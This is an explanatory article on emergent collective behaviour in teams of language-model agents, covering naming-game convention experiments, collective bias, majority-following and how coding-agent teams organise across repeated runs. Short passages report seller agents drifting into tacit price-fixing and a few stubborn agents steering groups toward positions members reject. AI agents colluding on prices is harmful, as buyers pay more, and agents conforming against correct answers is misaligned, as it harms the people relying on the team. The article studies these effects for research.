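# Emergent behaviour in teams of AI agents that repeat a task: how collective patterns arise and how to detect them

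## What is emergent behaviour in a team of agents, and what does repetition add?

Emergent behaviour in a team of AI agents is a pattern in the team's behaviour that no one instructed it to produce and that its members do not show when tested alone. For example, agents that sell goods may keep prices high without agreeing to, or a group may settle on one name for an object when ten names would work equally well. Researchers have looked for such patterns in simple computer models for decades, and agents that run on large language models give them much more to study. Developers now run groups of these agents on the same task repeatedly, so researchers can test whether a pattern is typical of the group or occurred by chance in one run.

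A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. On its own it only returns text. It becomes an agent when it acts in steps towards a goal, using tools, messages or files. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a model plus a *harness*, the ordinary code that builds the prompts, passes the model's output to its tools, feeds the results back and starts the next step. A team is two or more agents whose actions affect one another, whether they cooperate or compete.

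In a simple example, four coding agents, A, B, C and D, have to build a small program that reads a list of household expenses, checks the entries, works out who owes whom and prints the result. All four run the same model and receive the same prompt, which describes the whole program but does not assign its parts to particular agents. They have a shared folder, a tool for sending messages and a fixed set of tests for the finished program. The *configuration* is everything fixed before the start (models, prompts, team size, tools, channels and task). A *run* is one execution of the task from start to finish. *When Agents Coordinate* (Destefanis and Aste, 2026) uses nearly the same vocabulary for teams of coding agents and treats any single run as one sample from the range of behaviour that a configuration can produce.

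A *round* is one step within a run in which the agents act and then see some result. In the example, each agent reads its messages and edits some files, the tests run, and all four agents see which tests failed. In many coding teams, the agents don't act in step like this. The agents that Destefanis and Aste studied work as parallel processes, and a server logs every message with its sender, recipient, size and time. A researcher can divide such a log into rounds afterwards, but has to choose where each round begins and ends.

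### Three kinds of repetition

Suppose that in one run agent C writes the file that joins the other agents' parts together, although nobody gave it that job. To find out whether this was an accident, a researcher empties the folder, deletes the messages and starts the same configuration again, say a hundred times. These *fresh runs* start from the same state and share nothing. If one agent does all the joining in 70 of them and two agents write rival versions in the other 30, the first pattern has an estimated frequency of 70%.

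Which agent does the joining is also informative. Four identical agents with identical prompts should each end up with the job about a quarter of the time. If C has it in 65 of the 70 runs, something in the configuration probably sets C apart, such as its place in the list of recipients or a process that starts a second after the others. The reason C fills the role may differ from the reason the role forms at all.

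Runs differ even when nobody changes anything. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found that single agents given an identical task mostly called the same tools in the same order but filled in different details. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026), a study of agents that operate websites, reports that outputs vary with the hardware even at a fixed temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. The same study distinguishes the share of tasks that succeed in at least one of three runs from the share that succeed in all three. If a pattern has a true frequency of 70%, the chance of seeing it at least once in three fresh runs is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%, while the chance of seeing it every time is 0.7³, or about 34%. The same three runs can therefore show that a team is able to produce a pattern without showing that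 it does so consistently.

To learn how C came to do the joining, one has to look at the *rounds* within a run, because a count over fresh runs doesn't show this. For example, all four agents might begin by writing the code that reads the expense list, and overwrite one another's work. In round 2, A claims this part in a message, and then B and D move on to the checking and the printing. C starts on the balances, finds that it needs everyone's function names, and asks for them. By round 4, C is the only agent that has all the names, and it writes the joining file. This sequence may explain how C came to do the joining, and a researcher could test that by blocking A's message or C's request and running the task again.

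Each round depends on the ones before it, so forty rounds of one run amount to far fewer than forty independent observations of the configuration. If C takes up the role in round 4 and keeps it until round 40, the role has arisen only once.

In *linked runs*, something persists from one run to the next, such as a file of notes, an agent's memory, a set of standing instructions, or model weights that training has changed between runs. For example, the agents may write down what worked at the end of each run, and the next run starts with that file in the folder. After the first run, the notes may contain the line "C joins the parts". By the tenth run, no other agent tries to join them. By the thirtieth, the file may also contain a rule about checking dates that solved a problem in run 4 and has slowed the team ever since. Fresh runs could never reveal such a rule, because each starts with an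 empty folder.

Linked runs can show whether a pattern accumulates, fades or drifts. They are weak evidence of how common the pattern is, because a chain of thirty linked runs is a single history. To address this, researchers can start several chains from the same state and compare them, counting each chain rather than each run as one observation.

Runs can become linked by mistake. Destefanis and Aste point out that a file that an agent writes to the workspace outlives the session that produced it. If the researcher in the example forgets to empty the folder between runs, the "70 out of 100" could be one accidental result that 69 later runs copied.

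### What makes a pattern emergent

G. H. Lewes coined the word "emergent" in 1875, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergence*, and its meaning has been in dispute for much of the time since. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, state that there is no single accepted definition. A workable definition for teams of agents is that a collective pattern is emergent if no instruction calls for it and members tested alone do not show it. A collective pattern here means a regularity in what the team does, as opposed to what one agent does.

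The condition about instructions excludes behaviour that the designer asked for. If the prompt had told C to join the parts, C would have been following instructions by doing so. Krakauer and colleagues make a similar point about engineered systems, whose behaviour people rarely call emergent because it was designed. In an intermediate case, the prompt says "divide the work among yourselves". The fact that the agents divide the work is then not emergent, but the particular division that keeps recurring might be.

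Testing each agent alone shows whether a team pattern is just a habit its members already had. If a single agent given the whole task always writes its tests before its code, then four agents that all write tests first are each showing that same habit. Division of labour is harder to check because one agent cannot divide work with itself, but a researcher can ask a lone agent many times which part it would take. If it nearly always chooses "the part that reads the list", but the team spreads out over all the parts, the members' separate preferences cannot explain the spread.

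*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of the dangers that arise when AI systems interact, uses a condition similar to this second one. It defines a behaviour as emergent when a whole made of interacting parts exhibits it but none of the parts does when viewed individually. Its standard example is the termite mound, which a colony builds proficiently even though a single termite may be incapable of building one.

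Unlike termites, language models have learned from many descriptions of how people form committees, set prices and share out work. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that this can make emergence hard to distinguish from retrieval. When agents converge on a norm, they may have produced it through their interaction or reproduced it from their training data. Testing agents alone detects some of this retrieval, but arguably not all. A model may have learned from human examples how to behave in a group of four, and that habit would not appear until three other agents were present. Krakauer and colleagues hold that in systems which learn from a complex environment, the large-scale pattern is never enough to establish emergence, and that one must also describe the local mechanism behind it. This is a good reason to study an agent team's rounds as well as its final result.

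Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, gives a more exact philosophical definition. He considers a system made of small parts and a rule for how they change from one moment to the next. A large-scale state of the system is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rule and the external conditions, but "only by simulation", that is, by working through the steps. His main illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their eight neighbours are alive. The rule fixes every step, but the only known way to find out whether a starting pattern of five live cells called the R pentomino will grow forever is to run it. After 1,103 steps, it settles into a stable state inside a region of 51 by 109 cells. Bedau contrasts this with *strong* emergence, in which the whole would have causal powers that do not come from the activity of its parts, an idea he finds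 uncomfortably close to magic.

The notion carries over to agents fairly well, with the models, prompts and harness supplying the rule. Bedau counts each chance event as an external condition, which would include the random draws by which a model picks its words. A run is then its own simulation. To get from single cases to a law, Bedau describes watching many random starting grids, counting how often a certain moving shape called a glider soon appears, and stating the result as a probability. Fresh runs of a team can be used in the same way to estimate how likely a collective pattern is.

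Still, the two definitions do not cover the same cases. One can probably learn whether the expense program will pass its tests only by letting the agents work, so a pass may be weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, even though the prompt asked for it. Conversely, a short equation might one day predict how often four agents settle on a single joiner. That pattern would then fail Bedau's test, even though no instruction requested it and no lone agent showed it. Bedau accepts that weak emergence is very common and often dull; even a knife's capacity to slice bread might qualify. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, would narrow the definition by also requiring that the large-scale states be compressible, meaning that a description much shorter than the full record captures them. "One agent joins the parts" is such a description. Messages with no regularity would not meet this requirement,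 even if they were impossible to predict.

In AI research, "emergent" most often has another meaning. In 2022 researchers began to call an ability of a language model emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of three-digit addition, where a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) was 8% accurate and one with 175 billion was 80% accurate. Critics replied that the scoring can make steady improvement look like a jump. If only a fully correct four-digit answer counts, and each digit is right independently of the others, a model that gets half of its digits right scores about 6%, and one that gets 90% right scores about 66%.

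Scoring does not seem to explain every sudden gain in ability. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked a continuous measure, the probability that a model gives to the correct next word, and found that some abilities still appear abruptly. They appear at random points in training, and on average earlier in larger models. However that debate is resolved, it concerns differences between models of different sizes. Emergence in a team is a difference between a group and its own members while the models stay the same. It need not be sudden, so a division of labour that takes thirty rounds to form can be as emergent as one that forms in two.

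### Why a good result is not enough

Ten agents can do better than one without any emergent behaviour, even if they never communicate. Suppose each agent estimates how many lines of code the expense program will need. If each estimate is off by about 10 lines, as often too high as too low, and the errors are independent, the error of their average is about 10/√10, or roughly 3 lines. Similarly, if each agent has an independent 20% chance of finding a certain bug, the chance that at least one of the ten finds it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, provided that a test can identify the right fix. These agents do not form a team, because the actions of one have no effect on another. Their combined results are an accumulation, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* distinguishes emergent behaviour from "mere accumulations".

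The arithmetic holds only if the agents' errors are unrelated, and ten copies of one model will tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of 0.5, the average is still off by about 7 lines, and most of the benefit is lost. The gain from pooling separate agents therefore varies with the model and the task, and one has to measure it before crediting a team with any further gain. The natural comparison is the separate-agents baseline, which is the pooled output of agents that worked alone.

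A team can show emergent behaviour even when it performs worse than its best member. For example, three agents may talk the fourth out of a correct answer, in which case their interaction produced the worse result, so performance and emergence are different quantities. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, examines the relations between agents' behaviour over time to distinguish an integrated collective from a mere collection of individuals. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, object that most claims of emergence in AI are informal. They would accept a claim only where there is synergy, which is information about an outcome that several agents carry only jointly.

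### Useful and undesired patterns

None of these definitions makes emergence good or bad. Groups of agents can form biases and overturn conventions, and Van Duijn and colleagues describe the mechanisms behind this as neutral but open to exploitation. Judging whether a pattern is useful requires a standard from outside the pattern. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides one by defining an objective for each agent and a separate objective for the system as a whole. As a first approximation, an emergent pattern is useful if it advances the system's objective without harming people outside the team, and undesired if it sets that objective back or does such harm.

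C's unassigned job of joining the parts would count as useful if runs with a single joiner produce fewer rival versions and pass more tests. It could stop being useful when the notes file carries it over to a program that needs no joining. Huang and colleagues describe an undesired pattern, in which seller agents drift into keeping prices high although nobody told them to collude. Each agent serves its own objective well, but buyers pay more. Whether this pattern counts as undesired depends on who writes the objective for the whole system, since the owner of one shop might well record the high price as a success.

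## How do repeated encounters produce a shared convention?

A convention is one of several equally good options that a group settles on. Driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, as long as everyone in a country does the same. A group can reach a convention without a leader or a vote if its members keep meeting in pairs, try to match each other and remember what happened. Researchers study this process with a simple model called the naming game, which they now also run with language models.

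### The naming game by hand

In the classic version, a group has to agree on a name for some object. Each agent starts with an empty list of names. At each step, a speaker and a hearer are picked at random. The speaker says a random name from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the hearer's list already contains that name, both agents delete every other name from their lists. Otherwise, the hearer adds the new name to its list.

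With four agents, a run might go like this:

1. A speaks to B. A has no names yet, so it invents "kiv", and B adds it.
2. C speaks to D. C invents "lom", and D adds it. Each name now has two supporters.
3. B says "kiv" to C, which adds it and now holds both names.
4. A says "kiv" to D, which also holds both names from then on.
5. C speaks to D and picks one of its two names at random. It says "kiv". D knows that name, so both delete "lom", and the group has a convention.

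If C had said "lom" in step 5, both agents would have deleted "kiv", and the group would again have been split two against two. But the odds after step 4 already favoured "kiv". There are twelve equally likely ways to pick a speaker and a hearer from four agents, and across these the next encounter has a 7 in 12 chance of strengthening "kiv", a 3 in 12 chance of weakening it and a 2 in 12 chance of changing nothing. Two chance encounters produced the lead, and the agents' memories made it an advantage in later encounters.

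The rules don't favour "kiv". Swapping the two names in steps 1 to 4 would give "lom" the same lead. Over many fresh runs, each name should therefore win about half the time when there are two names, and about a tenth of the time when there are ten.

### Language models in the naming game

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) reports experiments in which language models play a version of this game. Two randomly chosen agents each pick a letter from a fixed pool at the same time. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they differ. The prompt lists the agent's last five encounters, with both choices and the points, and tells the agent to collect as many points as possible. It describes a game between two players and doesn't mention a group or a change of partner.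 So the agents have a reason to match whoever they meet, but no reason to seek agreement across the whole group.

The main experiments used 24 agents and ten letters. Each group consisted of copies of one model: Llama-2-70b-Chat, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At first most encounters failed. Several letters stayed about equally popular for a while, and then one quickly took over. Three of the four models reached a shared letter by about population round 15, where a round is enough encounters for each agent to take part at least once on average. Llama-2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of up to 200 Llama-3 agents also agreed, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters. The larger groups needed about as many population rounds as the small ones.

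In a version of the experiment with only two letters, Q and M, Llama-3.1 agents that had matched in their first encounter repeated the same letter in the next 99.4% of the time. Those that had not matched switched letters 97.3% of the time. The prompt contained no recommendation to do either.

### How a group acquires a bias that its members lack

Some letters became the convention far more often than others, which would not be expected if all letters were equally good. The most frequent conventions also differed between models.

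Individual preferences partly explain the imbalance. When the pool contained the whole alphabet, single Llama-3 agents with an empty memory overwhelmingly picked A, and so the groups settled on A. But groups also consistently favoured one option in cases where agents tested alone had no measurable preference, which Flint Ashery and colleagues call collective bias.

The measurements for Llama-3.1 are detailed enough to follow the process by hand with four agents. Suppose A plays Q and B plays M, so they don't match, while C and D match on M. The agents then change partners, and each makes its most likely choice. A switches to M and matches C. B switches to Q and doesn't match D, which plays M again. M is now ahead. The table gives each agent's chance of playing M next and compares it with a mirror-image history in which Q and M are swapped, so that Q is ahead.

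| Agent | Its two encounters so far | Chance of playing M when M leads | Chance of playing Q when Q leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | a miss, then a match | 100% | 99.6% |
| B | two misses | 84.8% | 45.1% |
| C | two matches | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| D | a match, then a miss | 15.9% | 6.4% |
| Average | | 75.2% | 62.5% |

The columns differ because the model doesn't treat the two letters alike. The same lead helps M more than Q, mostly because agents in B's position, which have missed twice, return to M far more readily than to Q. Averaged over the eight most likely two-encounter histories, an agent chooses M 56.3% of the time, compared with 50.8% with an empty memory. Each extra M also makes the next agent more likely to meet an M, so this small preference grows until M becomes the convention.

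This calculation qualifies the claim that single agents are unbiased: they are unbiased when their memory is empty, but biased in how they respond to certain histories. The researchers measured this bias by giving those histories to a single model. A lone agent cannot generate the histories itself because that takes partners, so testing agents individually will miss this kind of bias unless the tester knows which histories to supply.

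Across the four models, the results for Q and M were as follows. The last two columns concern attempts to overturn a convention.

| Model | Lone agents choosing M | Groups settling on M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q | Committed agents needed to overturn M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 11 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Llama-3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 1 of 48 | 6 of 48 |
| Llama-3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 0 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
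| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

On their own, Llama-3 agents chose M slightly less than half the time, yet all 40 groups settled on it. The evidence for Claude is weaker. Its groups split 26 to 14, and 40 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. The effect also varies with the names. Llama-3 groups chose X over Y and "Alice" over "Bob" in all 40 runs, but F over J in only 24, a split that chance could easily produce.

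Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, followed this up with eleven pairs of words, four other models or model versions and far more runs. An agent that chooses between two words and remembers up to five encounters can be in only 1,365 memory states. The researchers recorded each model's probability of choosing each word in every state, then used these probabilities to simulate groups without calling the model again. This let them run each group of 24 agents a thousand times and study groups of many thousands of agents.

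Interaction strengthened some of the agents' starting preferences, created new ones where lone agents were neutral, and reversed a few. Single Llama agents, for example, preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". With the pair "her" and "his", groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents on "his", although lone agents of all four models had nearly the same tendencies. The researchers picked word pairs known to be sensitive to bias, so the results don't establish how often these effects occur with arbitrary words.

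Group size turned out to matter a great deal. GPT-4o groups choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and practically all runs with 1,000. In small groups, a few lucky early encounters can carry either word to victory. In large ones the luck averages out, and the steady tilt decides. The size above which the outcome was always the same ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. (A few combinations never settled: large Llama groups stayed divided between "less" and "more".)

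*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) counts a shared behaviour as a norm only if repeated runs under similar conditions can produce different outcomes. It concludes that the same game produces a norm in a small group but not in a sufficiently large one, where the outcome is fixed in advance. Whether or not one accepts this definition, a developer who tests a team of five and sees its choices vary from run to run cannot infer that a team of 5,000 would vary too.

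### Overturning a convention

Even a stable convention can be vulnerable to a few agents that refuse to follow it. Flint Ashery and colleagues started groups in complete agreement, with every agent remembering only matches on one letter. They then added a *committed minority* of agents that always played the other letter. For most models, they counted a convention as overturned if the group switched within 30 population rounds.

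Five committed agents in 24, or 21%, were enough to switch a Claude group's convention in either direction (last two columns of the table above). This is close to the 25% that earlier laboratory experiments found for people. An ordinary agent in such a group meets a committed one in 5 of every 23 encounters on average, so its memory of five encounters includes about one with a committed agent. The group abandons the convention even though, at least at first, most of what each agent remembers supports it.

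For the Llama models, the number of committed agents needed to change a group's convention depended heavily on which letter the group had started from. One committed agent in a group of 48 could move Llama-3 from Q to M, while the reverse took six. Llama-2 groups switched from M to Q only when a majority of agents, 16 of 24, were committed to Q. These thresholds are rough because they come from ten runs per condition, or three for Llama-3. The Llama-3 agents also had shorter memories and were in larger groups than the others.

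Llama-3.1 groups abandoned Q even without committed agents. This may be because agents deviate from Q to M more often than from M to Q, and their partners are more likely to follow. After two matches on Q, an agent plays M about 1.1% of the time, whereas after two matches on M it plays Q only 0.1% of the time. An agent that sees its partner deviate follows 94% of the time if the move is towards M and 84% if it is towards Q. These figures come from agents that remembered two encounters, not five.

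### What changes when agents see the whole group

Agents in the naming game learn only what their own partners did. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) studied the opposite case, in which each agent sees everyone's current choice, in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*. *Science Advances* published the paper in August 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*.

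Each agent starts with one of two meaningless opinions, "k" or "z", split evenly across the group. At each step, the software picks one agent at random and shows it a list of every other agent's current opinion, under random names. The prompt calls the other agents "friends" and asks which opinion the agent wants to support, without offering a reward or telling it to agree. The agents have no memory, and the list omits the chosen agent's own previous opinion. The software randomly swaps the two labels during the run to cancel any bias toward one letter.

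The researchers measured how often an agent picks an option given its current support. Let m be the option's share minus its rival's share, so that a 60–40 split gives m = 0.2. For nine of the ten models they tested, the probability of picking the option came close to

P = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which they call the majority force, says how strongly the model follows the majority. At β = 0 the agent ignores the others and in effect tosses a coin. At very high β it always joins the larger side. Physicists use the same formula for atoms in a magnet that tend to line up with one another. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the exception, and sometimes went against a narrow majority.

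The table shows how a lead changes when the formula is applied repeatedly, starting from 60% support. To keep the arithmetic simple, all agents choose again at once. In the experiment, they choose one at a time, so the shares change more smoothly but reach the same final values.

| Updates | β = 0.5 | β = 1.5 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 55.0% | 64.6% | 69.0% |
| 2 | 52.5% | 70.6% | 82.1% |
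| 3 | 51.2% | 77.4% | 92.9% |
| 5 | 50.3% | 88.4% | 97.7% |
| Eventually | 50% | 92.9% | 97.9% |

When β is below 1, each update shrinks the lead, and the group drifts back to an even split. When β is above 1, a small lead grows, whichever option has it.

However, growth alone does not make a group unanimous. With β = 1.5, a group of 50 agents usually has three or four dissenters. A group becomes unanimous quickly only if it usually has so few dissenters that chance can easily bring the number to zero. De Marzo and colleagues put this second threshold for β at about ½ ln N for a group of N agents, where about one dissenter remains on average. The threshold is 1.96 for 50 agents and 3.45 for 1,000. Below it, the expected wait for unanimity grows exponentially with group size, so a large group will in practice never become unanimous.

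In 20 runs with 50 agents, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached unanimity every time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. The threshold rose as the list of friends grew longer, and for most models the majority force also weakened. The group size at which the force equals the threshold is the largest that can be expected to agree: about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000, the largest size tested. The researchers did not test every model at that size, partly because of cost. When they let 150 Llama 3 agents split into factions after each failure to agree, the factions kept splitting until they were small enough to agree.

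The limit rose steeply with a model's scores on general benchmarks. All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, so if that trend has continued, current models should be able to agree in much larger groups. To test whether weak models fail because they can't tell which letter is more common in a long list, De Marzo and colleagues asked the models directly for the most frequent letter. In lists of 501 letters with a fairly even split, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 75%. Their very different behaviour in groups must therefore have some other source, such as how each model responds to a majority when the prompt asks for an opinion and not a count.

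De Marzo and colleagues found that large groups fail to agree, while Flint and colleagues, in the follow-up on the naming game, found that large groups nearly always agree, and on a predictable word. The results differ because of what the agents see. In the naming game, an agent reads five encounters whether the group has 24 members or 10,000, so its task gets no harder as the group grows. In the De Marzo experiment, each added member makes the list an agent reads longer and the majority's influence weaker.

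How well a formula like this predicts behaviour also depends on what agents see. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) replaced the language models in eight published simulations, including De Marzo's, with statistical stand-ins that take little compute. When all agents react to one quantity that describes the whole group, an average agent represents them well, and the error shrinks as the group grows. When each agent reacts only to its neighbours, the error may not shrink and can even grow. One should therefore not expect a single majority force to describe a team whose members read messages from only two or three colleagues.

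The De Marzo setting is also artificial because neither option is better. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that the results show "a basic ingredient" of coordination, not an ability to work together on complex tasks (Öz, 2026, *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*). His group has since tested questions on which the models do have preferences. Dolan (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* that a few stubborn agents could push a whole group into a position its members would individually reject, and that the group kept this position after those agents left. When a question has a correct answer, the same pressure to conform can lead a working team to the wrong one.

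### Interaction or recall?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, question whether the first naming-game study shows emergence or retrieval. The models in that study were probably trained on papers about such games, so an agent that recognises the setup may simply reproduce the outcome those papers describe.

To test whether models recognise the game, Barrie and Törnberg showed its rules to 14 models, ten times each. They asked whether the setup resembled a known theory, what to do after a match and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted that everyone would converge. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the names would help, since the structure of the game would still be recognisable. They also criticise the code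 for including the classic rule by which agents discard other names after a match, which they say makes it trivial that a successful name comes back.

In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli point out that the models' advice fits a two-player game. When they asked several models whether the opponent was one player or a whole population, every answer was one player. In a group, locking in the first successful choice would prevent a common convention, because some pairs would lock in Q and others M. They also argue that remembering how the game ends does not explain three other results. Groups develop a collective bias that differs from model to model, committed minorities overturn conventions that the supposed script would preserve, and Llama-3.1 groups abandon a working convention on their own.

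The reply is strongest on which convention wins. Nothing in the literature on coordination games implies that Q should lose to M, and the first study also found biased outcomes with random six-character strings that are unlikely to appear in any text. The 2026 follow-up found that different models can settle on opposite words from nearly the same starting preferences. Training surely shaped the response probabilities that produce these outcomes, but that is different from recalling a result. Recall of how the game usually ends could explain why a group agrees, but not why GPT-4o groups agree on "his" and Qwen groups on "her".

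The reply defends the discarding rule as a standard part of the game and notes that local success can hinder wider agreement, but it doesn't show what would happen without the rule. The follow-up gives better evidence because its agents drop only their oldest encounter when their memory is full, whether or not they have just matched, and their groups still converge and show collective bias.

The minority experiments prove less than the reply suggests. They rule out a fixed script that ends on one particular letter, but a model that had learned from books to match its partner would also change its choice after enough encounters with partners who play something else. The two habits that drive convergence, repeating after a match and switching after a miss, could also easily have been learned from descriptions of coordination, and none of the experiments shows otherwise. Asking models what they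 recognise cannot settle the question either, because their answers need not reflect what determines their moves. Flint Ashery and colleagues concede that it is hard to test conclusively whether a prompt overrides prior knowledge.

The objection therefore casts considerable doubt on the idea that agents discovered for themselves how to coordinate, but little on the finding that interaction selects the convention. A developer can still use such experiments to learn what a group of deployed agents will settle on, wherever the agents' habits came from, but a social scientist can't use them to learn how conventions could arise among beings that have never heard of them.

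Anagnou and Salge raise a related problem that keeping the game secret would not solve. The experimenters gave agents points for matching, and earlier models had already shown that such rewards produce conventions. The naming game therefore provides little evidence of what agents would consider worth agreeing on without a reward. De Marzo's experiment avoids this problem because it has no points. The worry about training data applies more strongly to it, though, because human writing is full of people who go along with their friends. In a check of five prompt wordings, two greatly changed how Llama 3 70B responded to the majority, while the stronger models' responses changed little.

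Barrie and Törnberg see two ways to settle the matter: use a game that cannot have appeared in any model's training data, or strictly control that data. Such a game is hard to invent if it must also be informative about real conventions. To control the data, one could, for instance, train a model on text that doesn't describe coordination games, then test whether groups of its copies still converge.

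## What do teams of coding agents do when the same task is run many times?

Agents in the naming game only have to match one another, whereas a team of coding agents has to deliver a working program and can organise that work in many ways. In August 2026, Destefanis and Aste published a study of how such teams organise themselves when they attempt the same tasks repeatedly. It covers 1,902 runs, plus 244 more in a sealed environment, with teams of one to sixteen agents. Every agent ran on the same fixed version of Claude Sonnet 4.6.

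The agents wrote small Python programs in two kinds of task. In the *shared-specification task*, each agent held a fragment of one specification, and the program had to satisfy all the fragments. In the *chain task*, the program was a pipeline in which each step used the previous step's output, and each agent owned one or more consecutive steps. A fixed set of tests, 22 for the shared specification and 25 for the main chain, determined whether a run succeeded.

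Besides team size, Destefanis and Aste varied whether the team had a named coordinator, whether agents were forbidden, allowed or required to coordinate through files, and whether the agents' instructions were compatible or contradicted each other on one point. They ran most configurations ten times. In every configuration, any agent could message any other agent or the whole team.

### Turning a run into a network

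Each run's log records the agents' messages and the files they read or write with their tools. Destefanis and Aste turn each log into a timed network whose nodes are agents and files. Each message, read or write is an edge with a time, a direction and a token count. Tokens are the word fragments that a model processes and that providers charge for.

For the four agents that build the expense program, such a network might begin as follows. After 10 seconds, A greets B, C and D with one message each, which makes three edges. After 40 seconds, B writes a file listing its function names, which adds an edge between B and the file. After 70 seconds, C reads that file, which adds an edge between C and the file. C then sends B two questions and later exchanges several messages with A and with D. A and B also exchange several messages.

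To find the lasting contacts, the researchers link two agents only if at least one of them sent two or more messages to the other. A's single greeting to D therefore doesn't count, and the remaining links are A–B, A–C, B–C and C–D. A and B have two partners each, C has three and D has one, so the average is 2 out of a possible 3. A second measure, clustering, is the share of cases in which two partners of the same agent are also linked to each other. A's partners B and C are linked, and so are B's partners A and C. C's partners form three pairs, but only A and B are linked. In total, three of the five pairs are linked, so the clustering is 0.6.

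The network records who contacted whom and when, but not what they wrote. For that, one has to go back to the transcripts.

### What the teams worked out for themselves

Larger teams send many more messages, but they also contain many more pairs of agents. The table shows teams without a coordinator on the shared-specification task, in one of two sessions. All thirty of these runs succeeded.

| Agents | Possible sender–recipient pairs | Messages per run | Messages per pair |
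|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6.1 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 12 | 28.5 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 56 | 71.3 | 1.3 |

On the chain task, doubling the team size multiplied the number of messages by about 3.8, close to the factor of 4 expected if every agent had to talk to every other. But much of this growth came from first contacts early in the run. On the shared-specification task in one session, 90% of the pairs that ever made contact had done so within the first fifth of the messaging period, while eight-agent teams in another session took about three fifths of it. After these first contacts, most repeat messages were between a smaller number of partners.

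The two main tasks have only four parts each, so half of an eight-agent team has no part of its own. Destefanis and Aste therefore built a chain of sixteen steps to study larger teams. Teams of four, eight and sixteen agents sent 21.4, 47.0 and 46.8 messages per run, so the growth stopped after eight agents, as the researchers had predicted before collecting the data. Between eight and sixteen agents, messages to a single colleague fell from 34.6 to 12.2 per run, while broadcasts to the whole team rose from 12.3 to 34.0. In twelve of the twenty runs with sixteen agents, the agents sent only broadcasts.

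At this point, adding agents no longer increases the number of messages the team writes, which Destefanis and Aste describe as the messaging cost of adding agents falling to zero. But the agents have more to read, because each broadcast in a team of sixteen goes to fifteen recipients. The number of messages received rises from about 121 per run to about 522.

The task strongly affects which lasting contacts form, as the next table shows. The sixteen-agent row comes from the sixteen-step chain, and the researchers had no comparable runs for the shared specification.

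| Agents | Most partners possible | Partners, shared specification | Clustering, shared specification | Partners, chain | Clustering, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.90 | – | 0.90 | – |
| 4 | 3 | 2.92 | 0.96 | 1.57 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 7 | 5.47 | 0.81 | 2.99 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 15 | – | – | 0.28 | 0.03 |

With a shared specification, nearly all agents keep talking to nearly all the others, while agents on the chain keep only a few partners. The very low figure for sixteen agents is partly due to the switch to broadcasts, which don't count as contact between two particular agents. The prompts didn't specify either pattern, but both follow fairly directly from who needs information from whom. An agent in the middle of a pipeline has to agree on data formats with its two neighbours and can ignore the other agents.

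### A coordinator in name only

No agent became a hub in either task. Destefanis and Aste searched for channels that carried significantly more than an even share of an agent's traffic. In teams of eight, they found none among 1,170 channels on the shared-specification task and two among 1,077 on the chain task.

Naming a coordinator did not change this. Only the coordinator's own prompt mentioned its title, in an extra clause, which may explain why the other agents did not send it more messages.

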